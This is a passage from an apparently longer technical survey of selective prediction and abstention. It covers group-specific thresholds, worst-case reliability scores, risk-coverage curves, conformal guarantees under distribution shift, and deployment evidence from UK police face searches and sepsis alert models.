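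A developer could also set a separate threshold for each group. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) compares this with a single pooled threshold for software that extracts information from documents. With separate thresholds, the developer can accept every answer in a group with few errors while keeping a strict threshold for a group with many. Some groups may have no threshold that meets the error limit.

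In the example, if each group had its own threshold, model B could answer all 900 majority cases, because its accuracy on them is 91.1% without abstention. It could also answer 70 minority cases at the medium threshold, which would raise its robust coverage from 77% to 97%. Separate thresholds would not help model A, because no threshold in the table brings its accuracy on the minority group to 90%.

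Separate thresholds for each group work only if the group is known when the system has to answer. An extraction program can use different thresholds for dates and addresses, because the type of field is known at that point. A bird classifier cannot use a separate threshold for waterbirds on land, because it has to predict whether the bird is a waterbird.

### Correct under every rewording

Another way to measure reliability is to alter each case slightly and count it as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a broad benchmark, includes a worst-case score of this kind. The benchmark makes mild changes to each question, such as different capitalisation or common misspellings, and takes the model's worst result across the versions.

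In HELM's results on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, one model's score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% under this rule. The model OPT had almost the same ordinary accuracy on two groups of cases, 51.3% and 50.8%, but its worst-case scores were 8.8% on one and 24.3% on the other. A model can therefore be about equally accurate on two groups but much less robust to small changes on one of them.

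Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar measure, reliable@k, in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. A task with $k$ related prompts scores 1 if the model passes all $k$ and 0 otherwise, and the reported score is the average over tasks. With $k = 1$, this is ordinary accuracy.

One benchmark extends IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. It adds nine "cousin" prompts to each original: three that reword it, three that add a compatible extra instruction and three that slightly change the requirement or the task. For example, one original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words, and one of its cousins asks for around 450.

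GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, passed the original prompt in 95.9% of tasks but passed all ten versions in only 78.4%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, dropped from 58.0% to 22.2%. Rankings also changed, with Gemma-3-IT-27B placing 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10.

Part of such a drop comes from requiring the model to pass every version of a task. If GPT-5 passed each version with a probability of 95.9%, and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in about 66% of tasks. Its score is higher, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. The score also depends on $k$ and on how different the prompts are. With four versions per task, GPT-5 scored 90.4% on rewordings and 86.5% with the extra instructions. A percentage therefore means little without a description of how the prompts were changed.

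Dong and colleagues distinguish reliable@k from pass^k, which is calculated by giving a model the same prompt $k$ times. They ran the models in a mode that always picks the most probable next word, so in their tests reliable@k measures sensitivity to wording, not random variation between runs.

These scores resemble robust coverage, but the model answers everything, so users don't learn in advance which answers to trust. A model could pass every version of 78% of tasks and still be unable to tell those tasks from the rest. Dong and colleagues tested whether failures could be predicted in two smaller models. When they asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was of following a prompt, its stated confidence ranked successes above failures only 55% of the time, where 50% is chance. A simple classifier using the model's internal state reached 76%. That might support some useful abstention, but probably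 not at a strict target.

The problem is easier when a program can check the answer. Dong and colleagues had models produce several responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if at least one met the requirement. Qwen3-4B with three responses per prompt scored higher than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B with one. A system with such a checker could also abstain when no response passes, although few real tasks have a reliable checker.

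### How the number can mislead

If the definition ignored groups with no answers, the easiest way to raise robust coverage would be to stop answering a difficult group. Suppose A abstained on the whole minority and answered the 900 majority cases with 93.3% accuracy. Its robust coverage would be 90%, higher than B's 77%, although B answers cases from both groups. Treating an unanswered group as a failure prevents this, but a model can still avoid that failure by answering only a handful of the group's cases.

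At a still higher threshold, A might answer 100 majority cases and one minority case, all correctly. Its minority accuracy would then be 100%, and that single minority answer would raise its robust coverage from zero to 10.1%. Requiring a minimum number of answers per group helps prevent this. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 of its cases, and in their main results every group had at least 134 answered cases.

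The minimum group size should depend on the accuracy target. A group with 25 right answers out of 25 has a Wilson lower limit of only 86.7%. For this limit to reach 90%, a group needs at least 35 answers, all correct. A 95% target requires at least 73, and a 99% target at least 381.

A real system can abstain on most of a group's cases without anyone intending it. *SIFT* (2026) tests a detector that checks the written reasoning of language models, at 49% coverage. The language changed in 38.2% of the cases on which the detector abstained and in 12.4% of those it accepted. If both percentages were measured at 49% coverage, the detector accepted only about a quarter of the cases in which the language changed.

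Robust coverage also depends heavily on the target. With the three thresholds in the example, it changes as follows.

| Target accuracy in every group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |
| 95% | 0% | 43% |
| 97% | 0% | 0% |

A few cases can change robust coverage sharply. If 3 of B's 65 correct minority answers at the medium threshold had been wrong, its minority accuracy there would have been 88.6%, and its robust coverage at 90% would have dropped from 77% to 43%. A full sweep has more thresholds and usually smaller steps, but the problem remains for small groups. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that reaches 89% in its worst group gets the same score as one that reaches 50%. Plotting robust coverage against a range of targets avoids much of this trouble.

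A model might miss a very strict target, such as 99% accuracy, because of errors in the labels. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident answers marked wrong in a test on trivia questions. Of these, 62 were valid alternatives or used only slightly different words from the passage than the expected answer did. High targets can also leave little coverage, even without a group requirement. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) reports coverage of 32.92% at a 1% error rate on familiar kinds of data, about twice the previous result.

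A low error rate among the answers a model gives does not by itself show that it abstains on the right cases. *I-CALM* (2026) tests this by asking a language model for its best guess after each abstention, then subtracting the share of right answers the model withheld from the share of wrong answers it withheld. The result is 0 if the model abstains at random and 1 if it withholds all its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

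In the minority group at the medium threshold, model B withheld 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 15 of its 80 right ones, for a score of 0.56. Model A withheld 18 of its 40 wrong answers and 32 of its 60 right ones, for a score of −0.08, which is slightly worse than random abstention.

### The area under the risk–coverage curve

Robust coverage looks at one target. The area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, summarises all thresholds at once. Risk is the error rate among answered cases, and $r(c)$ is the risk when the model answers a share $c$:

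$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\, dc$$

A lower area is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies abstention in scientific reasoning, estimates the area by joining the measured points with straight lines. HELM uses the area under a coverage–accuracy curve, where higher is better, and accuracy on the 10% of cases where the model is most confident.

The area uses much more of the data than a single threshold does, so a few lucky answers matter less, and nobody has to choose a target. But it gives equal weight to coverages that no user would accept, such as 5%. It also mixes the quality of the confidence scores with the model's accuracy. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, softmax confidence had an area of 20.5%, the best calibrator in the earlier table had 18.5%, and perfect ordering had 9.6%. Nearly half of the softmax area therefore came from wrong answers that no confidence score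 could fix. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Gu and Hopkins proposed extra measures for this reason, including the refinement score used in the study of legal texts.

The ordinary area under the risk-coverage curve also does not distinguish between groups. Joining the three points for each imaginary model, and assuming constant risk below the lowest coverage, gives areas of 4.2% for A and 2.8% for B. Suppose A now ranks its majority cases better, so that it gets 500 out of 500 right at the high threshold and 800 out of 800 at the medium one. Its minority results do not change, and it still gets 840 of the 900 majority cases right without abstention. A's area falls to 2.7%, slightly better than B's, but its robust coverage at 90% stays at zero.

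A developer could calculate the area for each group and report the largest. This would show A's problem, but not how many cases either model can answer at a given standard. The area is better for comparing confidence scores during research, and robust coverage is better for deciding whether a particular model meets a requirement.

A language model trained to say "I don't know" may have no adjustable threshold, in which case it has one coverage and one error rate, with no curve to integrate. To compare such a model with a threshold-based method, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the method's threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates.

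Comparing methods at the same coverage can change the conclusion. In its main results, *SIFT* compares its detector at 49% coverage with methods that had to judge every case. When all the methods could abstain, the detector's advantage shrank, and at 70% coverage it was statistically indistinguishable from one of the others. Comparing robust coverage avoids this mistake by holding the required accuracy fixed, provided that both models face the same groups and shifts and their thresholds are chosen in the same way.

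## Guarantees and audits: can reliability be promised before the data change?

A threshold that meets its accuracy target on old data may miss it on new data, as with the X-ray model at a second hospital. A change in the mix of groups can be enough to cause this. At the medium threshold, hypothetical model A's selective accuracy would fall from 94.8% to 81.8% if the minority group grew from 10% to 50% of cases. Any guarantee about new data therefore depends on an assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

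### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that guarantee a level of prediction-set coverage under one such assumption. Coverage here means how often the set of candidate answers contains the true one, not the share of cases answered.

The most common version works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled calibration cases that played no part in training.
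2. Score how badly the true label of each case fits the model's output, for example by subtracting the label's predicted probability from 1.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, and take the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. For each new case, include every label whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 10%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, each new set contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 30%. The guarantee for a new input $X$ with true label $Y$ and prediction set $C(X)$ is

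$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \geq 1-\alpha$$

The coverage guarantee holds because the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true for any model, although a poor model will need large prediction sets.

The argument depends on the calibration and test cases being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is true of independent draws from one source, but it may not be true if the test patients come from a second hospital.

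Exchangeability can also fail without any change of setting. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines. Their models gave a range of values instead of a set of labels, and the target was for 95% of ranges to contain the true value. A standard conformal method reached 96% on new engines when it was calibrated on whole engines that the model had never seen. It reached only 90%, and 78% in the worst band of remaining life, when it was calibrated on random readings from engines that also supplied training data, because those readings were too easy to predict.

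Fairly small changes in the data can do as much damage. *Robust Validation* tested the standard method on new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose makers had carefully repeated the original collection process. Prediction-set coverage was 88% on the new CIFAR-10 instead of 95%, and 80% on the new ImageNet instead of 90%.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average, over possible calibration samples and over groups. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage of the prediction sets typically varies by about 3 points around 90%. A model could omit the true label from every set for waterbirds on land, which are 1.2% of the training mix, and still reach 90% coverage overall.

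The guarantee also does not apply to a model that answers only when its prediction set contains a single label. Suppose such a model has 90% prediction-set coverage on 1,000 cases and produces one-label sets for 700 of them. If all 300 larger sets contain the true label, only 600 of the one-label sets do. The model then answers 70% of cases with a selective accuracy of about 86%.

### Limiting errors among answered questions

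Other methods give a guarantee for the answered cases directly. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, choose an uncertainty threshold for a language model so that the error rate among its answers probably stays below a limit. If $R(\hat{t})$ is the true error rate among questions answered at the chosen threshold $\hat{t}$, the aim is

$$P\big(R(\hat{t}) \leq \alpha\big) \geq 1-\delta$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it, set at 5% in the experiments.

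For each possible threshold, COIN counts the answers and errors on calibration questions and computes an upper limit on the true error rate. For 10 errors in 200 answers, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit of 8.3%, while a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality gives 13.7%. If the permitted error rate is 10%, this threshold would be allowed only under the Clopper–Pearson method.

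Wang, Duan and colleagues tested COIN on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, it retained 85% of the right answers from Qwen2.5-14B at a permitted error rate of 15%. This was 36 percentage points more than an earlier method, conformal alignment.

These retention figures need careful interpretation because a trial counts as zero if its test error exceeds the limit. With Vicuna-13B and a 25% limit, the Hoeffding version scored 92% and the Clopper–Pearson version 79%. The Hoeffding bound on error is always at least as high as the Clopper–Pearson bound, so it can never let the model answer more questions. Its higher score must come from fewer trials counting as zero.

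The search for a threshold also weakens the guarantee. COIN's formal rule accepts a threshold only if the upper limit on the error rate is acceptable there and at every stricter threshold. Taken literally, this would rule out all thresholds, because when only one answer gets through, the upper limit is 95% even if that answer is right. The implementation instead takes the largest threshold whose own limit is acceptable, and a threshold can pass this test by luck, as with robust coverage. A developer could avoid this by starting from a preset threshold that lets through a few hundred answers, then loosening it in preset steps until the first failure.

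COIN also assumes that calibration and test questions are independent draws from the same source. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers a simpler method with a similar aim, but it assumes exchangeability, and its control of the error rate is exact only in the limit of large samples.

This kind of guarantee can fail when the mix of questions changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models after making hard questions more common. A single threshold exceeded its error limit in 31–39% of trials, while separate thresholds for each group stayed at or near the limit. But in another comparison in the paper, setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty cut the share of questions answered from 85% to 48%. The error rate fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, so the system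 was abstaining more than its overall limit of 10% required.

### Protection within a set distance

One way to extend conformal prediction is to prepare for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. *Robust Validation* does this with several measures of distance. For the chi-squared distance between two mixes of groups, with old shares $p_i$ and new shares $p'_i$, the formula is

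$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{p'_i}{p_i}-1\right)^2$$

If prediction-set coverage is $\beta$ on the old data, the lowest it can be at any distance up to $\rho$ is

$$\beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

or zero if this is negative. At a distance of 0.01, 95% could fall to 91.9%. To guarantee 95%, a developer would calibrate for about 97.3% on the old data, which makes the sets larger. (With a finite calibration sample, the guarantee also needs a small correction.)

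Larger shifts require calibrating for much higher coverage. If waterbirds on land grow from 1.2% to 10% of cases and the other groups shrink in proportion, the distance is about 0.34, and guaranteeing 90% prediction-set coverage requires calibrating for 98.8%. If they grow to half of all cases, the distance is about 10.3 and the calibration level rises to 99.95%, at which point the sets may contain nearly every label.

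The method assumes that the real shift is no larger than the chosen distance, which nobody can know in advance. *Robust Validation* suggests finding parts of the calibration data where prediction-set coverage is poor and choosing a distance large enough to give adequate coverage there. This heuristic is reasonable, but future data may shift in ways that can't be detected in the calibration data. On the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the method raised coverage without making the prediction sets much larger.

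The method can also work when the inputs shift by more than the distance it is set to allow. In a test on nine regression datasets, the researchers set that distance to 0.01. In five of the datasets, the inputs had shifted by 0.02 or more and the standard method had fallen short of the coverage target, but the new method's prediction sets met it on average. The proof depends only on the shift in the scores, which can be much smaller than the shift in the inputs.

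### Reweighting the calibration cases

If a developer has unlabelled inputs from the new setting, another option is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble them. Lawal and colleagues describe the method, weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each calibration case gets a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common such inputs are in the new data. The threshold is then the score at which the weighted calibration cases reach the target share of the total weight, with the new case's own weight included in the total.

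Suppose there are 99 calibration cases with a weight of 1 each, and the new case has a weight of 6. The new case accounts for 5.7% of the total weight, so the calibration cases together account for only 94.3%. If the target is 95%, no finite threshold is high enough. The prediction then includes every possible value, which amounts to abstaining.

The guarantee holds only if the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, the old data include every kind of input found in the new data, and the weights are known. Lawal and colleagues tested what happens when these conditions fail, using 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The table shows weighted conformal prediction under their hardest shifts, again with a 95% target.

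| What is new | Share of cases answered | Prediction-set coverage on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete more than 28 days old | 3% | 67% |
| Buildings with more glazing | 0% | – |
| A power plant in the hottest quarter of hours | 5% | 93% |
| Yachts at higher speeds | 0% | – |
| Naval turbines at top ship speeds | 0% | – |
| Aircraft engines with a new type of fault | 63% | 97% |
| An air-quality sensor from December onwards | 32% | 95% |

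On average, the method abstained on 85% of cases. The other 11 methods always gave a range, and their average coverage was between 40% and 75%. Abstaining is the better response in the first five rows, where the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. The 67% for concrete is imprecise because it is based on about eight answers per run, but it shows that the few answers the method does give may not be safe.

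No guarantee supports the last two rows, although they look better. The inputs largely resemble the old ones, but their relation to the answer has changed, for instance because the air sensor aged. Reweighting inputs cannot detect or correct that kind of change.

The method abstained mainly because a few heavily weighted calibration cases decided the threshold. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. For the glazing data under a milder shift, it was only 12, and the method abstained on 54% of cases. Better estimates of the weights would not have prevented much of the abstention. When Lawal and colleagues used the exact weights on six datasets with the milder shift, abstention rose slightly, from 26% to 28%.

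### Guarantees within groups and for unknown mixes

A third approach, Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrates each group separately. It assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable within each group, but the group proportions can change freely. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration cases per group for a 90% coverage target and 19 for a 95% target.

Group-specific thresholds for prediction sets, unlike those for abstention, work even when the true label is part of a group's definition. The system needs to know only the background, because it can test the candidate label "waterbird" against a threshold calibrated on waterbirds, and "landbird" against one calibrated on landbirds.

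Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, address the case where nobody knows each new input's group or the new proportions. They train a second classifier to estimate the probability $\hat{\lambda}_k$ that an input belongs to group $k$. The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_k \hat{\lambda}_k\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1} \geq 1-\alpha$$

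where group $k$ has $n_k$ calibration cases, of which $m_k(q)$ have scores of at most $q$. An input that probably belongs to a difficult group therefore gets a higher threshold and a larger set. A second version averages the estimated probabilities over a batch of new inputs and uses one threshold for the batch.

In an experiment with 26 groups of ImageNet categories and 100 random mixes, both versions stayed close to the 95% coverage target. The standard method fell short on some mixes. Calibrating for the hardest group met the target on every mix, but its prediction sets had much higher coverage than necessary.

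The proofs assume that the new data contain only known groups and that the second classifier's probabilities are accurate enough under every possible mix of groups. The second assumption is demanding because, if an image could come from either of two groups, the probability of each depends on how common the groups are. One fixed classifier can therefore give accurate probabilities for every mix only if the inputs nearly always reveal their group.

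Wang, Bakman and colleagues also tried a version without group labels, which uses the calibration cases most similar to each new input. It met the target on most of the image mixes. When Llama-3-8B answered trivia and mathematics questions, this version reduced how much the share of detected wrong answers varied with the mix. However, it has no proven guarantee.

### When the average hides a failing class

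In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) audited the vision-language models CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage on ImageNet photographs, then tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same 1,000 object classes. Overall coverage was about 86% for all three models, but coverage in the worst class was zero.

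The zero reflects real differences in coverage between classes, not just the effect of taking the minimum over many small groups. If the true prediction-set coverage were 90% in every class, almost no class would fall below 70% by chance with about 50 sketches each, but 10–12% of classes did. The set contained the true label 97–99% of the time when a model's first choice was right, but only 65–75% when it was wrong, so classes that the models recognised easily kept the average high.

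Results on the photographs poorly predicted which classes would fail on the sketches. Measures from the photographs, such as accuracy and confidence in each class, had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19 with prediction-set coverage on the sketches. Accuracy on the sketches had a correlation of about 0.7 with coverage, but measuring it requires labeled sketches.

The table shows several attempted repairs for CLIP. Conf-OT uses unlabelled sketches to realign the model's scores with those from the photographs.

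| Method | Overall prediction-set coverage | Worst class | Mean labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard calibration on photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Separate class thresholds from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Conf-OT | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Separate class thresholds from labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT almost restored average coverage but did not help the worst class. Only labelled sketches raised worst-class coverage substantially, and even with 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, it reached only about 53%. Noise in the minimum across classes could explain much of the remaining shortfall from 90%. Raising the overall coverage target to 99.9% was a poor substitute, because worst-class coverage reached only 31% and the prediction sets contained 453 labels on average.

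Larger models didn't solve the problem either. The largest CLIP model tested got 61% of sketches right, compared with 48% for the smallest. But across the three model families, about 10–13% of classes stayed below 70% at every model size.

Sharma and Dutta also tried abstaining whenever a prediction set contained more than five labels. CLIP then answered 47% of the sketches, and 88% of those prediction sets contained the correct label. An answer could still be a set of five labels, and the result doesn't show which classes CLIP stopped answering.

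### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation for these failed repairs. It proves that old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs cannot, in general, determine the right threshold for each class when both the inputs and their relation to the labels may change.

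A hospital might find an unfamiliar shadow on a fifth of its X-rays. The shadow could be harmless, with the disease present only in the 5% of patients with familiar signs, or everyone with the shadow could have the disease too. The hospital's unlabelled X-rays would be identical in both cases, so any method that relies on them must produce the same prediction sets in both.

In the second world, 80% of the sick patients have the shadow. To include "disease" in the sets of 90% of sick patients, the method must include it for at least 87.5% of those with the shadow. In the first world, these inclusions add a useless label to 17.5% of all sets. Collecting more unlabelled X-rays wouldn't help, because they would look the same in either world.

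A method can still guarantee prediction-set coverage in every class without new labels by including every label in every set. Han and colleagues rule out a method that always achieves this coverage with sets as small as labelled data would allow. Their result also depends on leaving the shift unrestricted. If only the class proportions change, thresholds set separately for each class on old data remain valid. If only the inputs change, reweighting the old data can work, provided they include similar inputs.

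Their experiments show how much the type of shift matters. The table compares a single threshold with a separate threshold for each class, both calibrated on old data with a 90% target. NTU is a set of recordings of human actions.

| Shift | Overall prediction-set coverage | Worst class | Mean labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, new people | 88.1% → 88.1% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| NTU to another dataset and sensor | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
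| Clip art to photographs (65 classes) | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs (345 classes) | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

Separate thresholds nearly fixed the worst class in the third row but did almost nothing for it in the second. In the last row they helped the worst class, but average prediction-set coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. A developer with only the old data could not have told these cases apart.

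Han and colleagues therefore propose labelling a sample from the new setting and setting each class's threshold from that. For a joint guarantee that holds in all $K$ classes with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of labelled cases needed per class before any finite threshold is possible is

$$m \geq \frac{\log\big(\delta/(2K)\big)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With a 90% target and 95% confidence, the minimum is 74 labels per class for 60 classes and 101 for 1,000 classes. Meeting the minimum can still produce very large sets. In the NTU test with new people, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, which lacks the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large. Halving the permitted error in the thresholds takes roughly four times as many labels.

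Rare groups further increase the labeling needed, because most labels from a random sample go to common cases. Under the formula, each of the four Waterbirds groups needs at least 49 examples. If the groups appear in the same proportions as in the training data, finding 49 waterbirds on land would require labeling about 4,200 images on average.

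## Evidence from use: what the measures say about deployment risk

A hospital could know a model's error rate in every group and still not know how much harm the model would do. The harm also depends on how often each kind of case occurs, how serious each error is, how much of a burden abstention creates, and what happens to the cases the model passes on.

### An expected-cost formula

For each group $g$, let $p_g$ be its share of all cases, $e_g$ the share of its cases that the model answers wrongly, and $b_g$ the share on which the model abstains. Let $L_g$ be the cost of one error and $H_g$ the cost of handing on one case. The expected cost per case is

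$$\sum_g p_g\,\big(e_g L_g + b_g H_g\big)$$

Here $e_g$ is the number of errors divided by the number of cases in the group, including cases the model skips. Groups are often defined partly by the true label, so missed diseases and false alarms fall into different groups, and the harm from an error can differ between them.

Handing on a case takes a reviewer's time and may delay a decision. The reviewer can also be wrong. If time and delay together cost $T_g$, and the reviewer gets a share $q_g$ of the handed-on cases wrong, then

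$$H_g = T_g + q_g L_g$$

If the model answers everything and every error is equally harmful, the formula reduces to the average error. Worst-group accuracy depends only on the largest group error rate, regardless of the groups' shares or the harm from each error.

Models A and B from the section on robust coverage have the same average accuracy when the minority makes up 10% of cases. A is more accurate on the majority (93.3% against 91.1%) and B on the minority (80% against 60%), so their averages differ if the minority's share changes.

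| Minority share of cases | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 76.7% | 85.6% |

Error costs can also break the tie between A and B. Suppose an error costs 1 in the majority and 5 in the minority, and the minority makes up 10% of cases. Per 1,000 cases, A makes 60 majority errors and 40 minority errors, for a total cost of 60 + 40 × 5 = 260. B makes 80 and 20, for a total of 80 + 20 × 5 = 180. With these costs, A has the lower total only if the minority makes up less than about 2.2% of cases.

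At the medium threshold, A makes 42 errors and abstains 200 times, while B makes 27 errors and abstains 230 times. B therefore makes 15 fewer errors but abstains 30 more times. If all errors are equally harmful, B does less harm overall only if an abstention is less than half as harmful as an error.

That comparison assumes that both models should use the medium threshold. For B, abstaining at that threshold prevents 73 errors but adds 230 abstentions, which is worthwhile only if an abstention is less than about 0.32 times as bad as an error. For A, the limit is 0.29. If an abstention is 0.4 times as bad as an error, B does better than A at the medium threshold, but both models would do better if they answered everything.

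The limit of 0.32 is also the error rate B would have on those 230 cases if it did not abstain. Even if the reviewer's time were free, handing the cases on would reduce errors only if the reviewer got fewer than 32% of them wrong.

### Face searches by UK police

UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software lists the most similar faces that meet a set similarity threshold. If no face meets it, the software returns none, which is a form of abstention.

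The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software then in use by searching for 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches, the collection contained another photograph of the same person. In 3,914 others it did not, so any face above the threshold was a false match.

| Threshold | Correct match, everyone | Correct match, Black men | False match, everyone | False match, White people | False match, Black women |
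|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The large differences between groups appeared only in searches for people who were not in the collection. Average accuracy on searches for people who were in it did not show the problem, because with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Worst-group accuracy on the same searches would not have shown it either, because at a threshold of 0.80 the rate of correct matches was between 98.6% and 99.6% for every combination of ethnicity and gender tested.

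The worst group also changes with the threshold and the type of error. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced the most false matches. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. The individual figures are fairly rough. The cohort included 60 Black women, and the false-match rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points.

These rates come from a test with similar numbers of people in each group. The National Physical Laboratory also estimated the results if searches followed the pattern of arrests, in which White men make up 69% of the total. At a threshold of 0.70, the share of searches returning any false match would fall from 34% to 13% with the same software.

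The same reweighting at 0.80 gives an average false-match rate of about 0.6%. Around 70% of the false matches would come from searches for Asian men, who account for many more arrests than Black women, the group with the highest false-match rate (5.3%). Estimating total harm therefore requires both the false-match rate for each group and the mix of groups.

Estimating deployment risk also requires the number of searches. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, police used this kind of search 252,798 times in 2024. If half the searches were for people not in the database and the 0.6% rate applied, about 700 searches a year would produce a false match. The real number could be much higher, because the police database is about a hundred times larger than the test collection and so is more likely to contain a lookalike.

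### What the police did when the system returned fewer matches

The dispute over the threshold for police facial recognition gives some field evidence about the drawbacks of abstention. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system produced more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to reduce the disparity. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

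The higher threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory, even a rise from 0.70 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only 8 points, so most of the leads the police lost may have been false. Alternatively, the police pictures may have been much worse than the laboratory's, which were mostly sharp portraits, so that many correct matches also fell below the threshold. The drop is consistent with both explanations, and a cost estimate would depend heavily on which was right.

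The two kinds of harm also fall on different people. A lost lead hurts the police and perhaps a victim of crime, while a false match can turn someone in the database into a suspect. The police felt the effect of lost leads immediately and had a clear reason to complain.

The group error rates showed who was more exposed to false matches, but the harm also depends on what officers do after a match. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match, and an arrest count can also leave out lesser harms. Shaun Thompson, whom a separate live camera system misidentified in London, says police held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

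The Home Office says that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. This should reduce the expected harm from a false match, because officers would reject most of them. But the review seems to be uneven. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes a police inspectorate report that found some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". The report also found that some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, which led to inappropriate action in a few cases.

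This evidence covers how officers treat the matches they receive, but not what they do when a search returns nothing, such as whether they drop the inquiry or find the suspect another way. Any estimate of the harm from an abstention is therefore still mostly a guess.

### Sepsis alerts and other clinical scores

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The model ranked patients by risk fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but it produced a high burden of alerts, most of them false, and results varied considerably between institutions.

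Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how the unit of counting affects the result in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay. Evaluators usually count each patient once, using the highest score before sepsis begins. Tuttle and colleagues compared this with counting every prediction, using data from 31,951 hospital stays.

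| | Counting each patient once | Counting every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of positive predictions that are right | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms for each correct one | about 6 | 24 |

Average accuracy would be almost useless here because sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays, so a model that never predicted it would be correct for about 97% of them. A worst-group figure would not have helped much either, since an AUROC of 0.82 still looks respectable. Neither measure predicts the alert burden, which depends on how rare sepsis is and how often the model makes a prediction.

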